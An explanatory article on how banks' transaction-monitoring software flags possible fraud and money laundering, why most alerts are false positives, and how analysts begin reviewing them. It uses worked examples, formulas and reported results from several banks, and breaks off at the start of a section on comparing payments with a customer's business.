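# Human review of AI-flagged transactions at banks, and how mergers come to be mistaken for fraud

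## How a transaction comes to be flagged, and why most flags are wrong

Banks monitor their customers' payments for signs of fraud and money laundering. Software first checks payments against a set of rules, or runs them through a statistical model, and raises an alert when something stands out. An alert means only that a transaction or a customer needs a look. An analyst (any bank employee who reviews alerts) then tries to work out whether the activity has an ordinary explanation. If suspicion remains, the bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the national financial intelligence unit, the government office that collects such reports and passes useful ones to investigators.

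In the United States that office is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs for the year from banks and all other businesses required to file, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Analysts closed far more alerts without filing anything, usually because the activity had an ordinary explanation, such as a house sale or a shop's strong December sales. A merger is one of the harder cases. It can change a company's name, bank, counterparties and payment sizes within a few weeks, and monitoring software detects each of these changes.

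### Fraud and money laundering are separate jobs

Fraud detection aims to prevent losses, typically from payments that the account holder did not make or was tricked into making. The bank has the best chance of preventing a loss before the money leaves, so a fraud system often scores a pending payment within seconds and can hold it. Recovery afterwards is inconsistent. FinCEN runs a programme that helps victims of online schemes try to recover stolen funds across borders. In fiscal 2025 it received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze about half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million within the year.

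Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts to disguise where they came from. The account holder may well be a willing party, and there may be no victim to complain to the bank. A single payment rarely reveals much, so monitoring for laundering usually looks back over days or weeks. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of $3,000 cash transactions that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. (The manual comes from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators agree on common standards. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind SARs.) Dutch banks do this monitoring after the transaction has gone through, according to the Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*.

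Fraud and laundering reviews therefore differ. A fraud reviewer has little time and mostly needs to settle whether the real customer meant to send this money to this recipient. The obvious way is to ask the customer, but an opinion article in American Banker points out that a call to the number on file may reach the criminals who set up the payment. A laundering analyst has longer and is trying to establish whether the activity makes sense for this customer. Asking is more delicate here, because the bank must not let a customer learn of a SAR. The mistakes also have different consequences. Wrongly holding a payment can delay a payroll or the closing of a deal, and the customer notices at once. A SAR filed in error stays in a government database, and its subject may never know.

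Many banks run fraud detection and money-laundering monitoring on separate software. In American Banker's *How the AI arms face upends payments fraud*, an executive at Oscilar complains that such systems share no context. Oscilar sells a combined platform, so he has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the problem matters for companies. The fraud system may keep holding a company's payments even after a laundering analyst has found a good explanation for the new payment pattern.

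### From payment to report

Suppose a furniture wholesaler normally receives between €5,000 and €20,000 at a time from domestic shops. One Tuesday €400,000 arrives from a foreign company that has never paid it before, and on Thursday the wholesaler sends €380,000 on to a third country. Both payments clear. That night the bank's monitoring system checks the week's activity. The payments match a rule for money that arrives and leaves quickly, a model scores the amounts as far outside the customer's normal range, and the system raises an alert.

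An analyst opens the alert and reads the customer's file and account history. The analyst may find an invoice for a hotel chain's bulk order and see that the onward payment went to the factory. If so, the analyst records that reason and closes the alert. If nothing on file explains the money, the analyst opens a case, a fuller investigation in which someone may ask the company for documents. If the case produces no good explanation either, the bank files a SAR.

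Most of the work happens early in this chain. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed banks in the last quarter of 2017, mostly about their European operations, and found that 67% of investigators did initial review, 22% did more detailed second-level work and 7% handled regulatory filings. Alerts can come from software, but they can also start with a branch employee who noticed something or with a police inquiry.

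According to the FFIEC manual, a US bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of several things, including possible laundering and an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It does not have to prove a crime. The ground that can catch unusual but innocent activity applies only if the transaction lacks an apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank also knows of "no reasonable explanation" after examining the available facts. The Dutch standard favours reporting slightly more, since banks report when they cannot reasonably exclude the risk. (Dutch banks still formally file "unusual activity" reports, and switch to suspicious activity reports in July 2027 under new EU rules.) Under either standard, the decision depends heavily on whether the analyst can find the explanation, which for a company is often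 in documents the bank does not hold.

The Dutch Banking Association stresses that analysts, not automated systems, currently decide whether to file a report. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, describes suspicious activity reports (SARs) as information for investigators rather than a judgment that anyone committed a crime.

### Rules, supervised models and anomaly detection

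A rule is a fixed condition, such as "raise an alert if a cash deposit exceeds €10,000", where the amount is the threshold. Auditors like rules because anyone can see why one fired, but rules are imprecise. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, so some people break their cash into smaller amounts to avoid the report, a practice called structuring. The FFIEC manual describes a bank whose structuring filter fires only above $10,000 a day and so misses customers who stay below that amount. Lowering the threshold to $9,000 would catch some of them, but it would also flag legitimate businesses, such as a busy restaurant that deposits its weekend takings on a Monday.

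Developers train a supervised model on historical activity labelled with the recorded results of earlier reviews, and it learns which combinations of features went with an outcome such as a SAR. It can weigh many aspects of a customer's behaviour at once, where a rule typically handles one, but it also reproduces earlier decisions. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that there is no gold standard for these labels, and that a more serious outcome, such as the bank dropping the customer, is not necessarily a more accurate label.

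Anomaly detection does not use labels. The system compares new activity with a baseline of what is normal for the customer or for similar customers, and produces an anomaly score that measures how far the activity departs from it. Because the score measures rarity, a launderer who has behaved the same way for six years will score low against his own history, and an honest manufacturer that has just bought a competitor will score high. The FFIEC manual warns about the first problem using the example of a check-cashing business, which should be withdrawing currency to pay its customers. If the business has always deposited large sums instead, the deposits will look normal against its own baseline and unusual only in comparison with other check cashers.

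Some banks add a triage model, which scores alerts after the rules have raised them. None of these methods escapes the arithmetic that follows.

### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a bank reviews 1,000,000 customer-months (each is one customer's activity over one month), and 1,000 of them are truly suspicious. The detector flags 800 of those and 1% of the legitimate ones.

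| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of all suspicious activity that the system flags, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that prove worth investigating, here 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%. The other 9,990 alerts are false positives, meaning the flagged activity turns out to be legitimate. An analyst working through this queue would see about twelve false positives for each alert worth investigating.

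Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. It gives the right answer for almost 99% of customer-months. (That says little, since a detector that never raised an alert would be right 99.9% of the time.) The trouble is that legitimate customer-months outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1, so 1% of the legitimate pile is more than twelve times as large as 80% of the suspicious pile. In general, if *b* is the share of activity that is suspicious (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the share of legitimate activity that the detector flags, then

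precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching more suspicious activity raises precision much less than flagging less legitimate activity does. Even if the detector caught all 1,000 suspicious customer-months, precision would rise only to 9.1%. To reach 50% at the original recall, the bank would have to cut the share of legitimate activity it flags from 1% to about 0.08%. Precision also depends on how common suspicious activity is. If it were ten times as common, the same detector would reach about 45%, so a detector can have reasonable precision on a risky group of customers and very low precision on a safe one.

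The alert still raises the chance that a given customer-month is suspicious from one in a thousand to about one in thirteen, which is a good reason to review the activity but not enough to accuse anyone.

The phrase "false positive rate" causes confusion because it has two meanings, which can give very different figures for the same system. Statisticians mean the share of legitimate activity that gets flagged, which is 1% in the example. Banks and their software suppliers usually mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 92.6%.

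A real bank can count its alerts and their outcomes, but it cannot count the suspicious customer-months that nobody flagged (200 in the table), so it can only estimate recall. According to the FFIEC manual, no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

### What banks have reported

The most commonly quoted figure, that 95–98% of alerts are false positives, is poorly sourced. Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) repeat it in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* without naming a sample of banks or a year of measurement. They credit Lannoo and Parlour (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering in the EU*, a task-force report from a Brussels think tank. Lannoo and Parlour themselves complain that good data on money laundering are missing. The range is probably best treated as a rule of thumb.

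Eddin and colleagues also provide more useful data of their own, a count, though from only one unnamed bank. Several of them work for Feedzai, which sells detection software, and they studied about half a million alerted transfers over roughly a year. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts were suspicious, so more than 97% of the alerts were false.

The Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America, a trade group, surveyed its members and found that on average 8.9% of alerts warranted investigation and 2.8% remained suspicious afterwards. The share of false alerts was therefore about 91% if that means alerts that didn't warrant investigation, or about 97% if it also includes those that investigation cleared. The opinion article in American Banker that reports these results does not date the survey. The results fit the coalition's November 2017 testimony to Congress, *Testimony of Daniel H. Bley* (Bley,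 2017), which estimated the false-positive rate at mid-sized banks at over 90%.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 larger US banks. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or roughly four for every hundred alerts. That ratio only approximates precision, because some SARs begin with an employee's referral and one SAR can cover several alerts.

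All of these figures are several years old, and most come from trade groups lobbying for lighter rules or vendors selling a remedy. According to a paper hosted by Swift, the bank messaging network, performance data are difficult to collate, and the ranges are much wider, with 70–95% of alerts false and 2–10% ending in a report. Still, in every count, only a small minority of alerts lead to a report, as the base rate would suggest.

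### What the term "false positive" covers

Swift's two ranges leave some alerts unexplained. If 80% are false and 5% end in a report, the other 15% are neither. EY's survey is the best evidence on what happened to them, because it breaks down by reason the alerts that did not end in a report.

| Outcome of alerts, late 2017 | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in a SAR | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
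| Worth investigating, but went no further | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Raised because of data errors | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
| Not worth raising | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

A bank that counts every alert that doesn't lead to a SAR as a false positive would report a rate of 94% for corporate banking. Ten of those 94 percentage points were alerts that a sensible analyst would have wanted to see, like the one for the furniture wholesaler, where both the alert and the explanation were reasonable. Another fifteen points came from bad data, which is more than twice the share that ended in a SAR. Correcting the records would fix those. Tuning the detector to suppress all of these alerts would also remove the reasonable ones. EY's sample was small, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the split between types of alert.

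Some alerts that a bank's statistics count as successes are also wrong. In ACAMS Today's *Artificial Intelligence*, Stacey Ivie, an officer on a law-enforcement task force near Washington, describes customers who withdrew cash at several branches in quick succession. The software flagged the withdrawals as structuring, and the bank filed a SAR. Investigators eventually learned from a teller that the branch limited how much cash it would hand out, so the customers had gone to the next branch for the rest.

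Some bankers apply the term to the reports themselves. Mijs, of the European Banking Federation, told a conference that 90% of SARs are "so-called false positives", AML Intelligence reported. The nearest hard figure is from Europol, cited by Lannoo and Parlour: authorities investigated further only 10% of the 1.1 million reports filed across the EU in 2019. In the Bank Policy Institute study, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. But a report can be useful even if law enforcement never contacts the bank about it. FinCEN says that 88.6% of the cases US tax-crime investigators opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject. These filings include SARs and routine cash reports. Only 11.7% of the investigations started from such a filing. Banks typically hear nothing more after submitting a SAR, according to the American Bankers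 Association.

With so little feedback, banks have reason to err on the side of flagging and filing. At the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *Implementation of FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence Rule* (2018), Greg Baer, then president of a bank trade group, said that supervisors judge banks on the SARs they fail to file, not on the value of those they do file. This is an industry complaint, but it is consistent with what the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes. The group says institutions have gradually lowered their bar for filing and report activity whenever they cannot fully verify that it is legitimate. Many of these institutions measure their monitoring by the share of alerts that end in a SAR. That share rises when a bank files more readily, even if its detector has not improved.

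## Choosing which transactions analysts see

Analysts see only activity that a detector scores above a threshold. The bank has to decide how to score activity and where to set the threshold.

### Rules and distance from a baseline

A rule gives only two possible scores, since activity either meets the condition or doesn't. The furniture wholesaler would trip a rule for accounts that receive over €100,000 and pay out most of it within three days. An alert for €101,000 would look the same as one for €10 million, so the bank could not rank them. Rules suit crimes that show up in only a few ways, such as structuring. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, point out in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* that rules are poorly suited to money mules (people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud). A mule may look only slightly odd on each of many features.

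A z-score measures how far a payment lies from the customer's own baseline:

z = (*x* − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the new amount, μ is the customer's average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts usually vary. If the wholesaler's receipts average €12,000 with a standard deviation of €4,000, the €400,000 payment has a z-score of 97.

Suppose the bank flags any payment with a z-score above 3. If payments followed a bell curve, about one in 740 would score that high by chance. Real payments are lopsided, with many small amounts and a few very large ones, so honest customers exceed 3 more often. Customers whose payments barely vary also exceed it easily. A company whose monthly rent is €10,000, give or take €50, gets a z-score of 6 when the landlord adds €300 for repairs.

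A large payment also distorts the baseline the bank uses afterwards. Adding the €400,000 to a history of 50 ordinary receipts raises the wholesaler's standard deviation to about €54,000. Another €150,000 from an unknown company would then score only 2.4 and pass without an alert. The bank can keep flagged payments out of the baseline, but then a company that really has grown, perhaps by buying a competitor, will keep triggering alerts long after an analyst has accepted the explanation.

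The z-score is good at catching a sudden change in one measure, but it misses a launderer who raises amounts gradually, because the baseline rises with them.

### Isolation forests

An isolation forest looks for customers who are unusual across many features at once. It relies on such customers being easy to separate from the rest. The method dates from 2008 and is still usually the first choice for anomaly detection, according to *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

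The algorithm takes a random sample of customers and picks one feature at random, say the largest payment received that month. It then splits the customers into two groups at a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample. It repeats this within each group, with a new random feature each time, until every customer is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Suppose the wholesaler's largest payment was €400,000 and everyone else's was between €5,000 and €20,000. A random cut between €5,000 and €400,000 has a 96% chance of landing above €20,000, which would isolate the wholesaler immediately. A customer at €12,000 has other customers' values on both sides and will usually take many more cuts to isolate.

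One tree is mostly luck, so the algorithm grows many and averages them. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, give the standard score as

*s* = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(ψ)), with *c*(ψ) = 2*H*(ψ − 1) − 2(ψ − 1)/ψ.

E[*h*(*x*)] is the average number of cuts needed to reach customer *x*, ψ is the number of customers in each sample, and *H*(*m*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. The correction *c*(ψ) accounts for larger samples needing more cuts. For samples of 256 it is about 10.2, so a customer who needs an average of 10.2 cuts to reach scores 0.5. An average of 4 cuts gives a score of 0.76, and an average of 14 gives 0.39.

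An isolation forest works best on customers at the edge of the data. Zheng and colleagues showed that it is less sensitive than a detector that measures the distance to a point's nearest neighbours when an anomaly has normal points on either side, such as an account that turns over far more than any household and far less than any real company. Isolating such a point takes cuts on both sides. Groups of anomalies can also hide one another. If a gang runs fifty mule accounts in the same way, the accounts form a dense cluster that resembles normal behaviour. Building each tree from a small sample reduces this problem, because few of the fifty end up in the same tree.

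### Models trained on past outcomes

OCBC's mule detector, for example, is a supervised model. It uses LightGBM, which builds small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' outputs are added to give a score that converts to a probability. The inputs are 280 features computed over periods of 7 to 180 days, such as the ratio of the past week's activity to the customer's 180-day baseline. The labels came from police seizure orders and from investigators who had confirmed or cleared a customer.

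Raw scores from such a model are not reliable probabilities, so the bank calibrated them, aiming for about 80% of customers who score 0.8 to turn out to be mules. For scores above 0.8, the predicted and actual shares of mules differed by about two percentage points on average. A z-score of 97 or an isolation score of 0.76 cannot be read as a probability in this way.

A supervised model can also learn that some unusual behaviour is harmless. The Dutch Banking Association suggests including features that point to low risk, such as payments to government agencies. But the model will use any feature that separates its labels, and the strongest single feature at OCBC was the customer's age. Older customers got higher scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they are more vulnerable to recruitment. The researchers say such features can lead to discrimination, so they need regular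 review.

Szalai and Horváth warn that supervised models tend to overfit known patterns and cannot detect new ones. The warning is probably a little too strong for banking, since a new scheme may affect the same features as an old one. *HSBC* (Katkov, 2023), a case study for the research firm Celent, reports that the bank's supervised system detected misuse of business loans although nobody had designed a model for it. Such a system would still miss a scheme that didn't affect the same features as earlier ones.

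People in the field disagree about whether there are enough good labels to train on. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) argues that labels are so scarce and subjective that supervised learning is almost infeasible. The Dutch Banking Association considers supervised learning generally the most effective method when a bank has enough past examples. The supply of good labels depends largely on the crime. OCBC started with only 2,176 labelled records, but victims report fraud and police issue orders against mule accounts. Complex laundering through companies produces far fewer clear labels.

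### Why anomaly detectors raise more false positives

Most rare behaviour is innocent, and an anomaly detector cannot distinguish the kinds that matter. An isolation forest picks features at random, so it gives payments at odd hours as much weight as money that passes straight through an account. A supervised model learns from labels which kinds of rare behaviour have led to reports before, and can ignore the rest. The Dutch Banking Association says that models trained without labels generally produce more false positives for this reason, and suggests using them only on riskier groups, such as customers with large transaction volumes.

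Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, measured the gap, though on synthetic data. Their test period held 1.43 million simulated transactions, of which 1,697 were laundering. The table converts some of their rates into counts. (The autoencoder is an anomaly detector too. It learns to compress and rebuild normal transactions, and flags those it rebuilds badly.)

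| Detector | Alerts | Laundering caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 152,464 | 525 | 0.3% |
| Isolation forest | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Autoencoder | 161 | 43 | 27% |
| LightGBM, strict threshold | 72 | 64 | 89% |
| LightGBM, top 5% of scores | 71,284 | 580 | 0.8% |

The isolation forest was nearly useless here, but the autoencoder, which also used no labels, did much better. The choice of anomaly detector therefore matters a lot. Combining all the models' scores reduced the alerts from 72 to 65 but lost five true alerts.

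Nahimana and Gaba emphasise that the strict model cuts the workload by a factor of roughly a thousand compared with rules. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because it caught under 4% of the laundering while the rules caught 31%. With its threshold lowered until it catches slightly more than the rules do, as in the last row, the model cuts the workload by about half, which would still be well worth having. The simulation also helps the supervised model by providing training data that no bank has, in which every laundering transaction is correctly labelled and follows one of 17 programmed patterns.

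### How banks combine the detectors

The Dutch Banking Association's August 2026 white paper starts from a bank's list of risks and matches a detector to each. A rule may be enough for structuring, provided the bank tests it. VAT carousel fraud, where companies trade goods across borders and one of them disappears with the tax, calls for a model because it leaves many faint signs that look harmless individually. For schemes not yet described, the bank runs anomaly detectors, has analysts review the results, and changes the detectors' features from time to time. Once analysts recognise a new scheme, developers can write a rule or train a supervised model for it.

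A bank can train one general model on features for every risk. It can pick up combinations, for instance that cash deposits resembling structuring are more worrying when transfers to a high-risk country follow. But good overall results may hide a risk that the model hardly detects.

Instead of one general model, a bank can use a set of focus models, one for each risk. The bank can give each model its own threshold and rebuild one that performs poorly without changing the others, and the analyst can see which risk caused the alert. Because developers train the models separately, they can miss combinations of risks. A large set also takes a lot of maintenance. The white paper allows for using both, with a general model as the base and focus models for particular risks.

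The bank must also decide whether a model will generate alerts or triage them. An alert-generating model scores every customer in its scope and raises alerts. A triage model scores only the alerts that rules have already raised, and the bank closes those below a threshold without an analyst reading them. A triage model cannot catch what the rules missed, so it can improve precision but not recall, while an alert-generating model can improve both.

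*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes a similar second stage, which would run in periodic batches and correct a first system's mistakes. According to the paper, detecting laundering quickly matters little because banks often have weeks to file a report. It also warns that relying too heavily on automation makes fines more likely.

When a bank replaces its rules with a model, the model will miss some cases that the rules caught. The Dutch Banking Association considers the standard of "no SAR left behind" unrealistic and asks instead for a net improvement, such as more SARs in total or fewer false positives.

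### Setting a threshold against staff capacity

If the 1,000,000 customer-months and 10,790 alerts in the earlier example represent one month at the bank, reviewing the alerts at 30 minutes each takes about 5,400 hours. An analyst who spends six hours a day on alerts for 20 days provides 120 hours, so the bank needs 45 analysts.

Suppose a bank has 20 analysts, who can review 4,800 alerts a month. The simplest solution is to sort customers by score and set the threshold just below the 4,800th score. The analysts can then review every alert, but how much crime the bank looks for depends on its staffing budget. If the bank hires ten more analysts, it will start flagging customers it ignored last month, although nothing about them has changed.

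The Dutch Banking Association says a bank should also consider how much missed activity it can accept and what its supervisor expects, and document its reasons. With good enough labels, a bank can instead set a target for recall, such as 95%, and calculate how many analysts it needs to meet it.

OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but its analysts can investigate only about 100. The bank set its threshold at 0.8, which gave the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 weights the two equally, but a bank may not want to, because missing a mule can cost a fraud victim their savings, while a false positive mostly takes up an analyst's time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that about one in five true mules scored below 0.8, but say that a lower threshold would produce more alerts than the team could handle.

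### What a triage model saves and loses

The bank with 10,790 alerts could add a triage model instead of hiring. Suppose the model removes 80% of the false positives and keeps 90% of the true positives.

| | All alerts | Left for analysts | Closed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 1,998 | 7,992 |
| Total | 10,790 | 2,718 | 8,072 |
| Share suspicious | 7.4% | 26.5% | 1.0% |
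| Review time at 30 minutes each | 5,395 hours | 1,359 hours | 4,036 hours |

About 11 analysts could now do the work of 45. In practice the saving would be smaller, because the model closes the easy alerts and the rest take longer than average. But the bank also discards 80 customer-months that deserved investigation, which lowers its overall recall from 80% to 72%.

One argument for accepting the trade is the time it would take to find those 80. Analysts would spend about 50 hours reviewing closed alerts for each suspicious one they found, compared with under two hours for the alerts that remain. If they used the 4,036 hours to review other activity and found more than 80 suspicious cases, or just over one per hundred reviews, the bank would detect more crime in total. The argument fails if the bank cuts analyst jobs instead.

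The alternative also has to be realistic. A bank with 20 analysts would not have reviewed all 10,790 alerts properly. It would have built up a backlog or rushed the reviews, and either could easily have lost more than 80.

The objection is that the 80 may have something in common. The loss is tolerable if they are scattered across minor matters, but if they include most of the bank's trade-based laundering, the bank has largely stopped monitoring for that crime without deciding to. The Dutch Banking Association asks banks to check that no single risk makes up a disproportionate share of what they miss, and points out that recall counts trivial and serious misses equally.

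The closed alerts are also ten times as likely to be suspicious (1%) as the average customer-month, and about fifty times as likely as activity that the rules never flagged.

A real bank also wouldn't know the figure of 80. It would have to estimate it by having people review a sample of closed alerts, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Reviewing 300 alerts would find about three suspicious ones on average, but could easily find one or six.

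Eddin and colleagues suggest a milder option, ranking alerts by score and having analysts start at the top. This works if analysts eventually review every alert. Otherwise, the bank has in effect closed the unreviewed alerts without acknowledging it.

So the trade-off looks acceptable if the law allows alerts to be closed automatically, if the bank uses the hours it saves to find other crime, and if sampling shows that the losses are spread across minor matters. Even then, a triage model may not do much to help companies in the middle of a merger. The Dutch Banking Association gives stable past behaviour as an example of a feature that lowers an alert's score, and a merger disrupts that stability.

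### Results on historical alerts

The 80% and 90% in the example come from Eddin and colleagues' 2021 study of one bank's alerts. They trained their models on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to choose between them and tested on the most recent 30%. This order matters because a model trained on later data can appear to predict outcomes that its training data already contained. But the test used only past alerts, and no analyst worked from the scores.

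Eddin and colleagues chose the 80% reduction in advance by setting the model to keep 20% of legitimate alerts. They then measured how many suspicious alerts it kept. Their first version used only each account's own payment history and kept close to 80% of the suspicious alerts. Counting how many counterparties each account had, and how many those counterparties had, raised that share by 11.6 percentage points.

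Features that measured how closely an account was linked to known suspicious accounts brought the total gain to 15.5 points, but only if the bank knew the outcome of every review immediately. With a more realistic delay of a week, these features added nothing beyond the counterparty counts.

Not every bank would get this precision. Suspicious accounts were rarer among the study's alerts than in the worked example, so the same model would reach a precision of about 12% on those alerts, compared with 26.5% in the example. The study also labeled accounts as suspicious based on whether the bank had filed a SAR. If an analyst had wrongly closed an alert, the study counted the model as correct for closing it too.

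OCBC's test on past cases has a similar weakness. Over four weeks in December 2025, the model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%. The test covered only cases that someone had reviewed, so the 82% is a share of the mules the bank already knew about, and the model's recall among all customers is unknown.

### Results on live alerts

OCBC has also used the model in production for a month, with three full-time analysts. Zhang and colleagues report the yield, or precision, which is the share of reviewed alerts that analysts confirmed as mules. The last two rows follow from their figures.

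| | Old rules | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 211 | 302 |
| Yield | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | 129 | 269 |
| False positives | 82 | 33 |

If these figures hold up, the analysts found twice as many mules with fewer than half the false positives. But the trial covered only one month at one bank, and the old rules and the new model may not have been applied to the same customers. Zhang and colleagues also report the 89% for 400 cases that analysts reviewed in December 2025, the same weeks as the test on past cases, so it is unclear how independent the live result is. The analysts saw the model's reasons, written out by a language model, before they decided, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

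The yields are also far higher than in general laundering monitoring, where a few per cent is normal. Even the old rules yielded 61%. They targeted a narrower group of customers, so a bank shouldn't expect 89% from a model that covers every kind of laundering.

HSBC's system is much larger and has run for longer. The bank developed it with Google and uses it as the main detector in place of rules, not to filter their output. Katkov reports that each month in the UK it examines the previous 24 months of activity, about 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts. This takes a few days, compared with about a month under the old system. HSBC's UK retail customers moved to it in the second half of 2021, UK commercial customers in the first half of 2022, and Mexico and Singapore later that year. Before each launch, the bank requires a test showing that the model outperforms the existing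 system in that country.

May, then a head of financial crime at HSBC, wrote in *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* (2023) that the bank's system found about twice as much suspicious activity in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail, with 60% fewer alerts overall. The gap between commercial and retail banking matters for mergers because the system helped less with companies.

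HSBC has described the 60% as a fall in alerts, in May's account, and as a fall in false positives, in *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*. Google Cloud's *Anti Money Laundering AI*, the developer's product page, also refers to false positives and credits HSBC with the measurement. If 5 in every 100 old alerts were worthwhile, precision would rise to between 25% and 50% with 60% fewer alerts, or to between 21% and 34% with 60% fewer false positives. HSBC gives only relative changes, so outsiders cannot work out which description is right or what the actual precision is.

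The figures compare the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before, adjusted for the season and leaving out the first month, when detection backlogs would have distorted the result. This is better than a test on old alerts because analysts actually investigated what the system flagged. But it cannot separate the model's effect from that of everything else that changed. For UK retail customers, for example, the year before launch included pandemic lockdowns, when spending was unusual.

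*How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) reports a later, slightly lower figure. Nish Ranatunga, HSBC's head of financial crime risk models, told a conference that the bank was finding more than twice as many SARs as under its rules, and finding them four times faster. Ranatunga added that machine learning was not the only reason, and a greater readiness to file could also explain some of the increase.

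## Investigating an alert, step by step

After an alert, the analyst tries to find out what the money was for, then records a decision in writing. Practice varies between banks, but a sensible order is to read why the alert fired, compare the payments with the customer's business and history, identify the other parties, and then look for an innocent explanation and for evidence against it. Contacting the customer usually comes late, because a careless question can do harm.

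### What first-level and second-level analysts do

A first-level analyst follows a written procedure to work through the queue of new alerts, closes those that the bank's own records explain, and passes on the rest. A second-level analyst takes the alerts that have become cases and can go back several years, look at related accounts, request documents and recommend a SAR. Bretton AI (2026), a company that sells software for this work, describes first-level reviews as repetitive and says second-level investigations don't fit a template.

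The division is clearest in sanctions screening, where a bank compares its customers' names with official lists of people it must not serve. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) sets out a typical first-level policy. The analyst may clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is someone else, meaning a date of birth that conflicts with every date on the list or a name that is really different. A new spelling of the same name or a different nationality is not enough. All other alerts go to the second level.

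Laundering alerts have no test as clear as a date of birth, so the first-level analyst has to judge whether an explanation is plausible. Here too, a wrong closure is worse than an unnecessary escalation. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a colleague's time, but after a wrong closure nobody is likely to look at the activity again. An analyst who is unsure should therefore escalate.

### Reading why the alert fired

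If a rule raised the alert, the reason for it is short, in this case that the furniture wholesaler received €400,000 and sent most of it abroad within three days. The analyst then needs to find out why the money left so quickly.

A model may have combined hundreds of features, and banks usually show the analyst the few that contributed most. The Dutch Banking Association gives an example for a customer with a score of 0.97:

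| Feature group | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Total cash paid in, last 3 months | 80% |
| Round amounts, last month | 15% |
| Total cash taken out, last month | 3% |

The analyst would start with the cash deposits. Some banks group related features into families, so the screen shows "abnormal cash patterns" instead of a standard deviation. Nahimana and Gaba propose also showing how far the account has moved from its own baseline over 30 days and whether the anomaly detectors also gave it a high score. That helps the analyst tell an account that has suddenly changed from one that has always looked odd.

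### What the contributions mean

The contributions usually come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here, the winnings are the gap between the customer's score and the average score, and the players are the features.

Suppose a model has only two features, a large payment and a new payer, and its average score is 1. It gives a score of 4 with only the large payment, 3 with only the new payer, and 10 with both, as in the wholesaler's case. If the large payment comes first, it adds 3 points and the new payer then adds 6. In the other order, the new payer adds 2 points and the large payment then adds 7. Averaging the two orders gives the large payment 5 points and the new payer 4, which add up to the 9-point difference between the wholesaler's score and the average.

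For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set of features *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only the features in *S* as input. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. OCBC's 280 features have too many orders to list, but the TreeSHAP method uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly.

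OCBC's contributions are in log-odds. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a jump in the past week's receipts relative to the past 180 days contributes +0.34, which multiplies the model's odds that the customer is a mule by about 1.4 (*e* to the power 0.34).

A Shapley value shows only how much an input contributed to the model's score. The wholesaler gets 5 points for the large payment and 4 for the new payer whether a hotel has ordered beds or a fraudster is moving stolen money, because the inputs are identical. The invoice that would distinguish the two cases is not one of those inputs. At OCBC, an older customer's age may appear near the top of the list, although age is not evidence of anything the customer did.

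So the list is useful for deciding where to look, but it is a poor reason for suspicion. Nahimana and Gaba designed their explanation so that analysts could paste it directly into the report to the authorities. This seems unwise unless the analyst also writes what the customer did and why no ordinary explanation fits, because an investigator can't do much with a model's feature weights.

### Comparing the payments with the customer's business

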